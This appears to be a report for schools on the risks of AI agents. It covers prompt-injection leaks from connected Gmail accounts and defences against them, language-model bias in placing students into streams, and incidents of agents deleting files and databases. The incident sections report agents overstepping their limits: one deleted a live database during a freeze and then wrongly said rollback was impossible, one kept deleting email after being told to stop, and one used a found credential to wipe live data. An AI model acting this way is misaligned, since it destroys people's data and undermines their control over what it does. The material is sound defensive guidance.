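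Researchers have found weaknesses of this type. In 2025, one allowed text in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which gathers information for reports, leak data from a connected Gmail account without the user doing anything. OpenAI fixed the weakness, and nobody has confirmed that an attacker used it, according to OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025).

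*Sikkerhedshul i ChatGPT* (Allan, 2026) describes another weakness, also now fixed, found by researchers at the security company Check Point. ChatGPT answered the user normally while also passing on information from the user's Gmail. The only visible sign was a small label showing that it had used the mail account. A teacher who received a satisfactory answer would have had no obvious reason to look further.

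### Defences that do not depend on the model's judgment

Suppliers train models to ignore planted instructions and add filters to detect them. These measures help, but attackers can adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. For most of these defences, the original tests had found that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, more than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences. Newer defences may work better, but a school should give little weight to a supplier's claim of a low attack success rate unless the testers could adapt their attacks to the defence.

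A sturdier approach is to limit what a deceived agent could do. To leak private data, an agent needs access to the data, exposure to an outsider's text, and some way to send information out. Security researchers often call this combination the "lethal trifecta". A school can remove any one of the three:

- An agent that summarises parents' emails doesn't need to send anything.
- An agent that sends reminders from the gradebook doesn't need to open incoming mail.
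- An agent that answers questions from the public about term dates needs to read and write, but it can do without student records. It could still send a false answer, since removing the private data protects only the data.

Some tasks need all three, such as replying to a parent who asks about their own child's marks. Something other than the agent must then check each message before it is sent. A person can do this, or ordinary software can compare each recipient with an approved list and block messages to anyone else. The software is less flexible than a person, but persuasion doesn't work on it.

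Developers can also separate reading mail from sending messages. One model reads the incoming mail but has no tools, and can pass on only a few fixed fields, such as a student number and a date. Another part of the system sends messages and never sees the mail. An instruction planted in the mail then cannot easily reach the sending tool, although whoever wrote the mail can still give a false date.

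Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed a stricter version in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system plans from the user's request alone, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks data from going where the rules forbid. It completed 77% of the tasks in a standard set with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That reduction seems modest enough to accept for an agent that handles children's records.

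Geoff Cox, an engineering leader in Seattle, applied some of these ideas at home when he built a bot that reads his email, his calendar and a school messaging app, then writes a digest for his family. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Bot Cuts School Email Volume 97% to One Daily Digest* that the bot sends only from its own account and only to a shared list, and never replies to schools or changes calendar events. It combines private data with text from outsiders, but an instruction planted in that text, if it worked, would be more likely to spoil a digest than to send private data to a stranger.

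The failures that mattered most to Cox were silent, such as a digest that skipped a source without warning. A missing message belongs with the six failures above, and it may be the hardest to notice because people rarely complain about a message they didn't know to expect. Cox turned each failure into a written rule and enforced several with automated checks. This evidence comes from one engineer's account of his own bot.

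### What automated messages do well

The benefits are real too. Cox's bot replaced more than 30 school emails a week, plus the messaging app, with about seven digests. For a busy parent that could mean noticing the one email that needs an answer. (Those figures alone amount to a cut of about three quarters, so the 97% in the headline must count something more.)

Stronger evidence, which predates generative agents, comes from Georgia State University. The university's automated assistant texted incoming students over the summer about unfinished tasks, such as financial aid forms, and answered their questions. Page and Gehlbach tested it in *How an Artificially Intelligent Virtual Assistant Helps Students Navigate the Road to College* (2017) by randomly assigning students to receive the messages or not. Among students who had already committed to the university, those who got the messages were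 3.3 percentage points more likely to enrol on time. Earlier programmes had achieved similar effects, but with much more work for staff.

In a later trial at the same university, Meyer, Page and colleagues randomly assigned students in a large introductory course to receive texts about their coursework (*Let's Chat*, 2022). The messages raised the share of students who earned a B or better by about eight percentage points, a large effect for such an inexpensive intervention.

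Both trials measured the value of a timely, relevant message, but not whether a generative agent writes better messages than staff do or how often it would get one wrong. The Georgia State assistant relied on answers that staff had prepared, and sent them the questions it couldn't handle. A school could therefore probably get much of the benefit from a system that chooses among approved texts, with far less risk that the system would make up a policy.

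### What official advice tells staff

*The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2026), the Department for Education's training for school and college staff in England, includes emails among the administrative uses of AI. It warns staff to be careful with references or reports for outside parties unless they have thoroughly reviewed and adapted the text. In the training, Olivia Raven, an assistant headteacher, reminds teachers that they are responsible for whatever they present to students, whatever tool they used to make it, and wants them to be open about having used AI.

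*Using AI Safely at School*, a poster for Australian schools, rates AI help with emails to families as medium risk, provided that the teacher makes the final edits. It rates automated email as high risk, with the instruction "Never allow AI to generate and send unreviewed emails." The poster comes from ySafe, a commercial provider of online safety services, and has no official force.

Both call for a person to read the text first, but they differ on student data. The poster treats entering students' names or grades into AI as a breach of privacy law and department policy. The English training allows personal data if the school has explicitly approved the use and put safeguards in place, and otherwise recommends anonymised examples. A teacher drafting a letter in a chatbot can follow either rule by leaving out the child's name and adding it later. An agent that sends the letter needs the child's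 identity and the parents' contact details, so before any teacher uses it, the school must decide whether it may handle student data.

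## What can go wrong when a system places students in streams?

Unlike a wrong message, which reaches a student once, a wrong placement affects every lesson in that group until someone changes it. In streaming, schools group students by judged ability and keep them in the same group for most or all subjects. In setting, they group students separately for each subject, so a student can be in a high group for mathematics and a lower one for English. Americans often call both tracking. Most of the recent research in England concerns sets, but an agent's mistakes would do much the same harm in any of these arrangements, so this section uses "stream" for all of them.

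### What a stream decides

A student's stream affects what they learn and who teaches them. *The Student Grouping Study* (Hodgen, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) observed mathematics lessons in English schools and found that top sets moved faster and focused more on the GCSE, the exam students take at about 16. In the earlier research it reviewed, lower sets tended to have less qualified teachers, a narrower curriculum and lower expectations. Some schools try to compensate by making these classes smaller.

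The stream can also determine which examination a student takes. GCSE mathematics in England has two tiers, and the highest grade available in the lower tier is 5, on a scale that goes up to 9. A student whose set prepares for the lower tier therefore can't earn the 6 or 7 that many colleges require for advanced mathematics. Without that subject, the student can't get into some university courses.

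Grouping students for one lesson is much less serious than placing them in streams. Suppose a teacher seats six students together to practise fractions because they did badly in last week's quiz. If one of them did badly only because they were tired, that student loses perhaps half an hour. But if the teacher keeps using the same six names, the temporary group gradually becomes a stream, even though nobody decided to create one.

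### How an agent places a student

The Canvas agent can place a student in a stream by adding a differentiation tag. An instructor can assign a quiz or a whole module to everyone with a certain tag, according to Instructure's *What are differentiation tags?*, and students can't see which tags they have. The University of Wisconsin-Green Bay tells its instructors that they can use tags to organise students by performance level.

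Canvas stores a tag for Monday's fractions practice the same way it stores a tag for a year-long lower group. Adding a student to either changes a single entry, and the tag stays until someone removes it. If a teacher asks for "some easier practice for the students who need it", an agent might reuse last term's "extra support" tag and give easier work to students who have since caught up.

Official classes are harder to change. UW-Milwaukee's *Canvas Sections, Groups, Assign To, and Differentiation Tags Comparison* explains that Canvas represents them as sections, which often come from the institution's student record system, and that instructors at the university can't add students to sections by hand. An agent with the same permissions couldn't either, but it could create an unofficial stream inside a class by giving the students with one tag easier modules all year. An agent with write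 access to the student record system could change one field from "Maths 2" to "Maths 3" and so give a student a new teacher, a new timetable and perhaps a different examination.

The agent may also sort by ability when nobody asked it to. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) gave students' test scores to six models and 100 people in the United States and asked them to divide the students into mathematics study groups. Each model did the task 100 times. Five models separated the students by apparent ability, while GPT-4o and the people often spread the high achievers across the groups. The researchers ran this test in 2024, and newer models may choose differently. But the instruction allowed either kind of grouping, so a teacher who wants mixed groups should ask for them.

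### How accurately do schools place students now?

An agent's errors are best judged against those that schools already make. Connolly, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *The misallocation of students to academic sets in maths*, examined 9,301 first-year students at 46 English secondary schools. For each school, they kept the sets at their actual sizes and worked out where each student would have gone based only on mathematics scores from the end of primary school. One school had put 11 of 17 students with the same score in the top set and the other six in the middle set.

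After setting aside 508 students whose scores fell on a boundary, the researchers found that 31.2% of the rest were in a different set from the one their scores implied. Schools had placed 15.7% too high and 15.5% too low. The odds of a girl being in too low a set were about 1.5 times those of a boy. Compared with White students, the odds were 2.4 times as high for Black students and 1.7 times as high for Asian students. (Odds exaggerate differences in probability. Schools had placed 29% of Black African students too low, against 14% of White students, which is about twice the share.)

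Family income had a weaker effect. Students who had ever qualified for free school meals, a rough sign of low income, had 1.22 times the odds of being in too low a set, though this result was of borderline statistical significance. In the raw figures, schools misplaced these students more often than others, both in sets that were too low and in sets that were too high.

A set that differs from the test result is not always a mistake. Many secondary teachers distrust the primary school tests, some schools buy their own, and a teacher may know something about a student that no test shows. Connolly and colleagues argue that such reasons should affect all groups about equally, so the uneven pattern suggests a problem in the system. Their argument is reasonable, but an imperfect test can produce some unevenness by itself when groups have different average scores. Because of missing data, the comparisons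 by sex, ethnicity and income also covered only 4,609 students. The 31.2% is therefore better evidence that schools place students inconsistently than a measure of how often they are wrong.

### What streaming does to attainment

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether streaming helps. Reviews of older studies, many of them American, typically find a small benefit for high attainers and a small loss for low attainers. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), an English charity, funded the Student Grouping Study to get more relevant evidence. The study compared 28 schools that taught mathematics in mixed classes with 69 similar schools that used sets, following students aged 11 to 13 from September 2022 to July 2024.

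The effect sizes below are differences in average mathematics scores, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores spread. A negative number means students in the mixed schools did worse.

| Students | Number in the analysis | Effect of mixed classes compared with sets (95% confidence interval) | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14,877 | −0.05 (−0.14 to 0.03) | One month less |
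| Low earlier attainment | 4,378 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.13) | No difference |
| Eligible for free school meals | 2,883 | 0.01 (−0.08 to 0.10) | No difference |
| High earlier attainment | 5,360 | −0.14 (−0.25 to −0.03) | Two months less |

Only the result for high attainers is clearly different from zero. Low attainers learned about as much in sets as in mixed classes and were more confident in mathematics in schools with sets, contrary to what critics of setting would expect. However, the schools had chosen for themselves whether to use sets or mixed classes, and about 29% of students were missing from the final analysis. *Does the Student Grouping Study really support a call to back setting?* (2026) compares the headline result to a medical trial and argues that no hospital would change its treatment on such evidence. That criticism is fair for the overall effect but weaker for the high attainers.

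These averages compare whole schools, so they don't show what happens to a student in the wrong set. *The achievement gap*, by Hodgen, Taylor and colleagues, comes closer by examining 2,944 students in 76 English schools that used sets. After allowing for earlier attainment, it found that students in the top set did significantly better in English and mathematics than students in the middle and bottom sets. Part of the gap may exist because schools picked students for the top set who were already about to improve. But if any of it comes from the teaching, a capable student placed in too low a set does worse as a result.

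### Do language models place students differently by background?

Researchers have run many tests of bias in educational uses of language models, but only a few involve placement. The most relevant, *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026), tested six models in the role of school counsellor. The models read short descriptions of invented American students and chose one of four answers to each question. The ten situations included course placement and selection for gifted programmes, and one question asked whether the student suited remedial, intermediate or advanced work. The researchers kept each description the same and changed only how it identified the student, using 14 labels for race and sex, family income or immigrant background. They collected 243,000 answers, including answers to a version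 with no label for comparison.

Each answer received a score from 1 to 4, and the researchers measured bias as the difference a label made to the average score. The difference averaged 0.19 points when the description was vague and 0.07 when it gave concrete figures such as grades and attendance. A shift of 0.07 would leave most students in the same stream, but it could move some who were close to a boundary.

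The models tended to steer affluent students towards advanced courses. Without academic information, they rated students from immigrant families 0.34 points lower for gifted programmes. But when a description was vague and negative, such as one calling a student inconsistent and sometimes disengaged, they rated Black boys 0.56 points higher for gifted programmes than an unlabelled student with the same description. The models may have been correcting for possible prejudice in the description, but a student who gets into a course on that basis may not be ready for it.

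Of the models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the least biased, with no significant overall difference for 13 of the 14 labels. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest gap between rich and poor students, and DeepSeek Reasoner remained biased even when given concrete figures.

GPT-5.2 did much worse in a second placement test. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (Entezami, Lan and Endres, 2026), three models divided classes of 28 invented students into four project teams of seven. Each model made 11,200 assignments, with varying amounts of information about the students. In one version the models saw only names, which the researchers had chosen to suggest a sex and one of seven nationalities. All three models tended to put men in the team that wrote the core software and women in the team that designed its appearance. A man's odds of being placed in the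 design team rather than the core team were 0.12 times a woman's with GPT-4.1, 0.05 times with DeepSeek V3.2, and less than 0.01 times with GPT-5.2.

The two tests differ in ways that may explain this. Adamczyk and colleagues asked about one student at a time, so the model could give every student the same answer. Entezami and colleagues made the model fill four teams, so it had to separate students, and a slight bias could decide every placement when it had only names. When the researchers also listed students' skills, the models chose one of the two suitable teams more than 99% of the time, but women were still more likely to get design roles than equally qualified men. Project teams differ from ability streams, but streaming also normally involves filling a limited number of places, so a school shouldn't assume that a model which rates individuals fairly will also divide a class fairly.

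### What tests of related tasks add

Streams usually depend on marks, so biased grading could lead to biased placement. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers in standard English, then rewrote them with grammatical errors, in slang, or in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They told two models to mark the content and ignore the style. On essays, the non-native phrasing still lowered the mark by 1.35 points out of 10 with one model and 0.90 with the other. It made little difference in programming, and in mathematics the only significant penalty was 0.40 points with one model. The size of the essay penalty is uncertain, because the test used only 20 essay questions and rewriting an argument can make it less clear as well as less formal. Even so, a school that streams by English essays has more reason to worry about this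 bias than one that streams by algebra tests.

Disability has had less attention. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) tested four models' feedback on 600 essays by 13- and 14-year-olds, attaching different descriptions of the student to the same essay. When the description mentioned a learning disability, a language need or certain racial backgrounds, the feedback often contained more praise and less substantial criticism. Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects. Education Week (2026) notes that the test left out the newest models. The study didn't involve placement either, but a student who gets only praise has less help in reaching a higher stream.

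First language mattered in tutoring too. In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) had five models tutor a simulated student in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and varied what the models were told about the student's background. Tutoring quality varied more with first language and immigrant background than with sex or family income. The most capable tutors were not the fairest, so buying a stronger model may not solve the problem.

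Bias can also favour disadvantaged students. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) tested four openly available models on 30,000 invented college applicants. The models consistently favoured those from poorer families, even after the researchers allowed for academic performance. Some colleges might want that result, but they should choose it themselves.

None of these tests had an agent place real students or tracked what happened to them. They show that background can change a model's output in tasks close to streaming, but not how many students a particular product would misplace.

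### How a placement goes wrong

Missing context is probably the most common cause of a wrong placement. A record may show three low marks but not the bereavement behind them, or an absence but not the hospital stay that caused it. At launch, the Canvas agent couldn't retrieve information from outside Canvas, according to Instructure's *What IgniteAI Agent can't do*, so it wouldn't have had access to what a parent had told the school office. A teacher who knows the student may supply the missing fact if someone asks before the placement takes effect.

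Removing sensitive information from the record helps only partly, because other details can stand in for it. A name can suggest sex and ethnicity, and an essay can reveal that English is the writer's second language. A school could hide names and addresses from the model, but not the writing style of an essay it wanted the model to judge. The model can also receive information about a student's background without a teacher typing it in. The Hechinger Report points out that many educational databases and learning platforms already hold detailed information about students.

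A model can also give different answers for the same record. Adamczyk and colleagues ran part of their test five times on one model and found a correlation of 0.89 between runs, which is high but still leaves room for borderline students to change streams. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) reports that earlier exchanges in a conversation affected the marks a model gave, and advises teachers to grade each piece in a separate session. An agent that works through 200 students in one session might treat the last student differently because of the first 199. Small changes in wording can also affect marks. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) describes a failure in which a model gave unfairly low marks, and warns that a test using only one prompt would miss it.

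The hardest errors to detect are those that later data seem to confirm. Suppose an agent tags a capable student "lower group" in September. Canvas then shows the student easier modules, which leave out some of the algebra taught to the upper group. In December, all the students take the same test, and this student can't answer the algebra questions. The agent treats the low score as evidence that the tag was right. The score is accurate, but the placement helped to cause it. If the groups took different tests, the school would learn even less, because full marks on an easy test don't show whether a student could manage a harder one.

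Hidden tags make this worse, since students are unlikely to question a label they can't see. Even correcting a tag can affect a student's grade, because if an instructor removes a student from a tag after the student has submitted an assignment, Canvas stops counting that submission unless the student is also assigned the work some other way.

### Could a consistent system do better?

A system that applied one rule to everyone could improve on schools' current record. It would not have split 17 students with the same score between two sets. It would also be easier to test than a teacher, who can't judge the same student twice without remembering the first time. A school can give a model the same record under two different names, compare the answers, and repeat this hundreds of times before any student is affected.

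Better use of test scores may help disadvantaged students in particular. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (2025) examines the effect of showing teachers test results before they finalise their advice on which type of school or course a student should enter. Among students heading for vocational tracks, the scores led teachers to raise their advice more often for those from poorer families. Teachers seem to have underestimated these students at first. Richer students who scored below the usual threshold for higher advice were more likely than poorer ones to get it anyway, and the paper suggests that parental pressure may be the reason. A fixed rule would be less open to that pressure.

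But this is mostly an argument for consistent data, and a school doesn't need generative AI to sort a spreadsheet by test score. By the measure that Connolly and colleagues used, a simple sort would have misplaced nobody. A language model could add information that the scores leave out, such as teachers' comments, but Adamczyk and colleagues found the most bias when comments were vague. To justify using one, a supplier should show that it places students better than both the simple sort and teachers do.

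A fault in a widely used product could also place the same kind of student too low in every school that bought it, whereas teachers in different schools make different mistakes. An audit could find such a fault and allow it to be fixed everywhere at once, but only if someone carries out the audit. It would be less risky to have the agent list students whose sets don't match their scores without moving anyone, though teachers might still defer to the list.

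### Two hundred students

A hypothetical example shows how much the timing of a review matters. Suppose a school has 200 students, 60 of whom belong in the upper stream and 140 in the lower. An agent puts 10% of each group in the wrong stream, and the upper stream has no limit on places.

The agent wrongly leaves out six of the 60 students who belong in the upper stream, and wrongly puts in 14 of the 140 who don't. That makes 20 misplaced students. The upper stream now has 68 students, made up of the 54 whom the agent placed correctly and the 14 who shouldn't be there. So although the agent is right about 90% of all students, about one in five in the upper stream is in the wrong place. (With a limit of 60 places, each student wrongly put in would take a place from someone who belonged there.)

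If the school has three terms a year and reviews placements once a year, the 20 students spend a total of 60 student-terms in the wrong stream. If it finds and corrects every error after one term, the total falls to 20. An agent that made three times as many errors would therefore leave students in the wrong stream for no more time in total than this one does with a yearly review, provided the school corrected every error after one term.

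Reviews won't find every error, because the school has no list of correct placements to check against. Moving students can also be difficult. Hodgen and colleagues recall that timetables got in the way of accurate placement in an earlier English trial of better setting practice. In *High-attaining maths pupils make more progress when grouped by attainment*, the EEF still advises schools to make it possible for students to move between sets.

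The overall error rate can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group. Suppose that 40 of the 200 students speak another language at home and that 12 of them belong in the upper stream, the same proportion as among everyone else. The agent still wrongly leaves out six students, but five of them are among these 12.

| Students | Belong in the upper stream | Wrongly left out | Share left out |
|---|---|---|---|
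| Speak another language at home | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| Everyone else | 48 | 1 | 2% |
| All students | 60 | 6 | 10% |

A supplier could truthfully report a 10% error rate in both directions even if a capable student from the smaller group had a two in five chance of missing the upper stream. Separate accuracy figures for each group might not reveal the problem either. If one of the 14 students wrongly placed in the upper stream also came from the smaller group, the agent would have placed 85% of that group and 91% of everyone else correctly, which looks like a modest gap. The school has to count how many students in each group belonged in the upper stream but were left out by the agent.

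Small numbers limit what one school can learn this way. If the six errors fell at random among the 60 students, five or more would fall in the smaller group less than once in a thousand times, so the school would have good reason to suspect the agent of bias. But three or more would fall there about 9% of the time. A school that found three could not rule out chance, even though the agent would have left out 25% of the capable students in that group and 6% of the others. To distinguish a bias of that size from chance, the school would need several years of results, data from other schools, or a test that changes only the details that suggest a student's background.

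## What can go wrong when a system runs programs or changes files?

The Canvas agent can do only what Canvas's programming interfaces allow. Some agents can use a computer's command line, where a user types instructions as text and the computer carries them out. Developers give these agents a tool whose main field holds a command, and the computer runs whatever the model writes there. The agent can then rename 400 files, convert old documents, or write and run a short program that merges three spreadsheets, even if its supplier never planned for those tasks. But a mistake can also do far more damage than one made through a tool with a few fixed fields.

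### Why one command can do so much

Commands usually run with the user's own permissions, so the agent can delete anything the user can, including files on a shared drive that colleagues rely on. One command can cover thousands of files, and a small slip can change which ones. Suppose a teacher has folders called "Notes", "2023" and "Notes 2023", and asks an agent to delete the last of them. On a Mac, the right command and a disastrous one differ only in their quotation marks:

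```
rm -rf "Notes 2023"
rm -rf Notes 2023
```

With the quotation marks, the computer deletes "Notes 2023". Without them, it reads two separate names and deletes "Notes" and "2023", with everything inside them, instead of "Notes 2023". The letters "rf" make it delete each folder and its contents without asking for confirmation.

A file deleted by clicking on it normally goes to a recycle bin and can be recovered, but a command can delete files without using the bin. The investor Nick Davidov gave Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop computers, permission to remove temporary Office files, and it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs. Nothing appeared in the Trash, according to Particle's *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos*, and he had no separate backup. He was able to restore the photographs after Apple's support staff told him that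 its iCloud storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days.

### William Baude's lecture notes

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes, then went to lunch. The next day he wrote on X that Claude had deleted "a year of con[stitutional] law lecture notes and my current syllabus". PC Format's *Masz prawo być zły* (2026) reproduces the post.

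Baude also published a screenshot of the message he found when he came back. In it, Claude said it had accidentally deleted the final syllabus for autumn 2026 and all the 2023 class notes in the main folder, according to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026). It had found one wrong page reference, involving pages 484 and 485, but had not made the edits, according to Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026). The message asked whether Baude could restore the files through Dropbox, an online storage service, or wanted Claude to try. PC Format translates the message as saying that nobody could restore the files, but Sina's translation, that nobody had restored them yet, fits better with the offer to try. Baude recovered everything through Dropbox and told the story as a warning.

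The cause of the deletion is still unknown. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire* quotes an apology in which Claude blamed "my own carelessness", but it doesn't explain what happened. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that nobody has disclosed which model Baude used or how it reached his files. A misread instruction, a fault in the file tools and overly broad permissions all remain possible. Anthropic does not appear to have explained the deletion publicly. The lost notes had similar names and were in the same folder, so one wrong command could have removed them, though this is a guess.

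Read-only access, enforced by the computer, would have prevented the loss in any of these cases. Claude only had to read the notes to check their page references. It could have given Baude a list of corrections, and the one correction mentioned in the reports would have taken him a few seconds to type. If he wanted Claude to make the edits, the software could first have shown him every file it was about to change. A current syllabus marked for deletion would have stood out in a list of edits to old notes.

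Baude was also lucky to learn of the deletion immediately. Without Claude's message, he would soon have noticed that the syllabus was missing, but he might not have opened the 2023 notes until he next taught those classes. Storage services often keep deleted files for only a limited time, so the copies could have been gone by then.

### Commands aimed at the wrong files

In September 2026 a developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, to copy some files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of the eleven tasks went well, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). For the last one, Claude Code had to rebuild a test area containing 614 folders that were pointers to the developer's working files. While clearing the old version, it followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files. About 7,300 of those were meant to be deleted,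 but the other 48,218 were originals. Cross says the deletion took 103 seconds and cautions that nobody has independently verified the account.

If the account is accurate, the agent treated the pointers as part of the copy, so a more forceful instruction to protect the originals would probably not have helped. A restricted workspace, where the operating system blocks the agent from changing files outside a set area, would have helped. The block has to depend on each file's actual location, because a rule based on folder names would have allowed this deletion. A preview could also have helped, even if the developer had read only the total of 55,550 files, which was more than seven times what the developer expected.

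Agents have also deleted home directories, the folders that hold all of a user's own files. Claude Opus 5 mistook one for a temporary backup and deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. In August 2026 another developer wrote, in a post shared by Campbell (2026), that Claude had been building a sandbox, or restricted workspace, and tested it by running a command to delete the developer's real home directory. The sandbox didn't work, and the developer lost everything. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes what may be the same incident. An institution should test a restricted workspace with disposable files before giving an agent access to any others.

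Most of these accounts began as social media posts by the people affected. They all involve Anthropic's products, so they can't show whether other companies' agents are safer.

### An instruction is not a lock

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems (Fortune, 2025). On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

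The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not roll it back. But the rollback worked, as Lemkin wrote in a later post quoted by LatestLY. The Stack points out that Replit's guide for new users had described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr writes that the agent "lied" (the quotation marks are SaaStr's), but the model may have produced a plausible answer without checking. Claude's suggestion to try Dropbox turned out to be right, but Baude could not have known that from the message alone. After a loss, staff should stop the agent and check the supplier's documentation, or ask whoever runs the backups, before they accept what the agent says about recovery.

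The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, since the agent could still delete the database. Replit did not dispute its agent's role. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". Replit then gave each new app separate development and live databases, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Changes go into the development database, and a developer has to move them to the live one by hand. The company also planned a mode in which users could discuss a project with the agent without letting it change anything, according to Tom's Hardware. With either measure, protecting the live data no longer depends on the model following an instruction.

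A school can do something similar by giving the agent a copy of the timetable and having a staff member load the finished version. With student records, working on a copy protects the originals from deletion, but the copy contains the same personal data, which the agent could still disclose.

### Access that the task did not need

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live data in 2026 while an AI agent was working on a test system. The agent, which ran on Claude inside the programming tool Cursor, was trying to fix a problem when it found a token, a kind of password that programs use, for the company's infrastructure. It then reportedly deleted the live data and the backups, as Cross recounts. Jer Crane, the company's founder, said this took about nine seconds.

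Separate credentials are the main protection against this kind of failure. The company gives the test system a password that the live system rejects, and keeps live passwords where the agent can't read them. A wrong command can then damage only the test system, which the company can rebuild. Many offices would lack this protection because staff keep passwords in spreadsheets and old emails, where an agent searching a user's files for help with a problem can find them.

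The outage involving Amazon's agent Kiro also resulted mainly from the agent's access, which it had inherited from an engineer. Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than AI, and argues that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. Amazon is partly right, because an engineer with the same access could have run the same commands. But Wang and colleagues point out that the people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent, so they had no chance to stop it.

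Whichever explanation is fairer, the remedy is to give the agent its own account, with access only to what the task requires, instead of having it use an administrator's. A separate account also makes it easier to identify the agent's changes later. If the agent works through a teacher's account, the school's system may record those changes as the teacher's.

### Backups within the agent's reach

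PocketOS lost its backups along with its database because the agent could reach both. The developer who lost 48,218 files used Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files, but the deletion also destroyed the copies Git kept on the same computer. Git could still list the names of thousands of missing files, but it no longer had their contents. A backup like this protects against an editing mistake, but not against an agent that has permission to delete the backup.

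Synchronised folders have a related weakness, because a service such as iCloud copies every change, including deletions, to the user's other devices. By the time Davidov looked for his photographs, iCloud had already copied the deletion. He got them back because iCloud has a separate feature that keeps deleted files for a while.

Cross concludes that a backup must be out of the agent's reach, and gives Baude's Dropbox as an example. The advice is sound, but Claude may have been able to reach the Dropbox backup too. Claude offered to try the recovery itself, and if it could restore files through Baude's Dropbox account, it might also have been able to delete them there permanently. It is safer to keep backups under a separate account and let the agent's account add new versions but not erase old ones.

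### When "stop" does not stop the agent

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that runs on a user's own computer and can edit files and execute commands if the user allows it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked at Meta on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, connected it to her email. By her account on X, she told it to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval, but it began deleting them without approval. She told it to stop from her phone, but it continued until she ran to the computer and shut the program down.

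Yue thought the size of her inbox caused the problem. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the software around the model may replace the earlier part with a summary. She believed the summary left out the instruction to wait. The same setup had worked on a test inbox, which was too small to cause the problem. An institution should therefore test an agent on about as much data as it will handle in practice.

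An agent may fail to follow a stop message, just as it may fail to follow the original instruction, and it may not receive the message until the current command has finished. A dependable stop control instead ends the program running the agent or cancels the agent's access to the account. Staff need to be able to use this control from wherever they are.

Even with a good stop control, a person can be too slow to prevent damage. At 540 files a second, an agent would delete about 5,400 files in the ten seconds it might take someone to react. A limit on the number of deletions helps more. For example, the software could pause the agent after 20 deletions, regardless of the model's output, until a person checks what was deleted.

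### What a school or office has at stake

Baude's files mattered mostly to him, though his students needed the syllabus. A school's central records matter to far more people. If an agent deletes part of the student records, the office may not know which children have severe allergies or which adults may collect each child. If it deletes the timetable, hundreds of students and their teachers will be unsure where to go. The school may have a backup of both from the night before, but restoring it can erase work that other people have done since. Replit's guide warned that a rollback discards all changes made after the chosen point. In a school, those changes might include the morning's attendance and a parent's new phone number.

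Wrong changes can be worse than deletions because they are harder to notice. Suppose a teacher asks an agent to sort a spreadsheet of marks from highest to lowest, and the agent writes a short program that sorts the marks but leaves the names where they were. Most students now have someone else's mark. The number of students, the average and the top mark are still correct, so a quick check finds nothing wrong, and the school might use these marks to decide who moves to a higher stream. Ordinary software could catch the error by comparing each student's mark before and after the sort, since sorting should never change it.

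If an agent's program puts the wrong hours into the payroll file the day before payday, the error can reach every employee's bank account by the next morning. Restoring the old file would correct the school's records, but the school would still have to recover the overpayments and quickly pay anyone it had underpaid the difference. An agent that helps with payroll should write only to a draft and have no access to the system that sends the payments.

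## Does a person's approval keep the action under control?

An approval step works only if a person notices a bad action before it happens, whereas read-only access and separate accounts protect files even when nobody is paying attention. The Canvas agent's approval screen relies on a person noticing, as does the advice to schools never to let AI send an email that nobody has read. In recent experiments, people approved many actions they should have refused, though the rate depended a good deal on what the screen showed them and how many requests they had already seen.

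### What can the person's role be?

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. The table applies them to a letter to parents about a school trip.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | What the teacher can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
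| 1 | Operator | The teacher plans and writes the letter, and the agent helps on request | Everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | The teacher and the agent agree a plan and divide the work | The teacher can edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the teacher about content and tone | The teacher can pause the agent and request changes |
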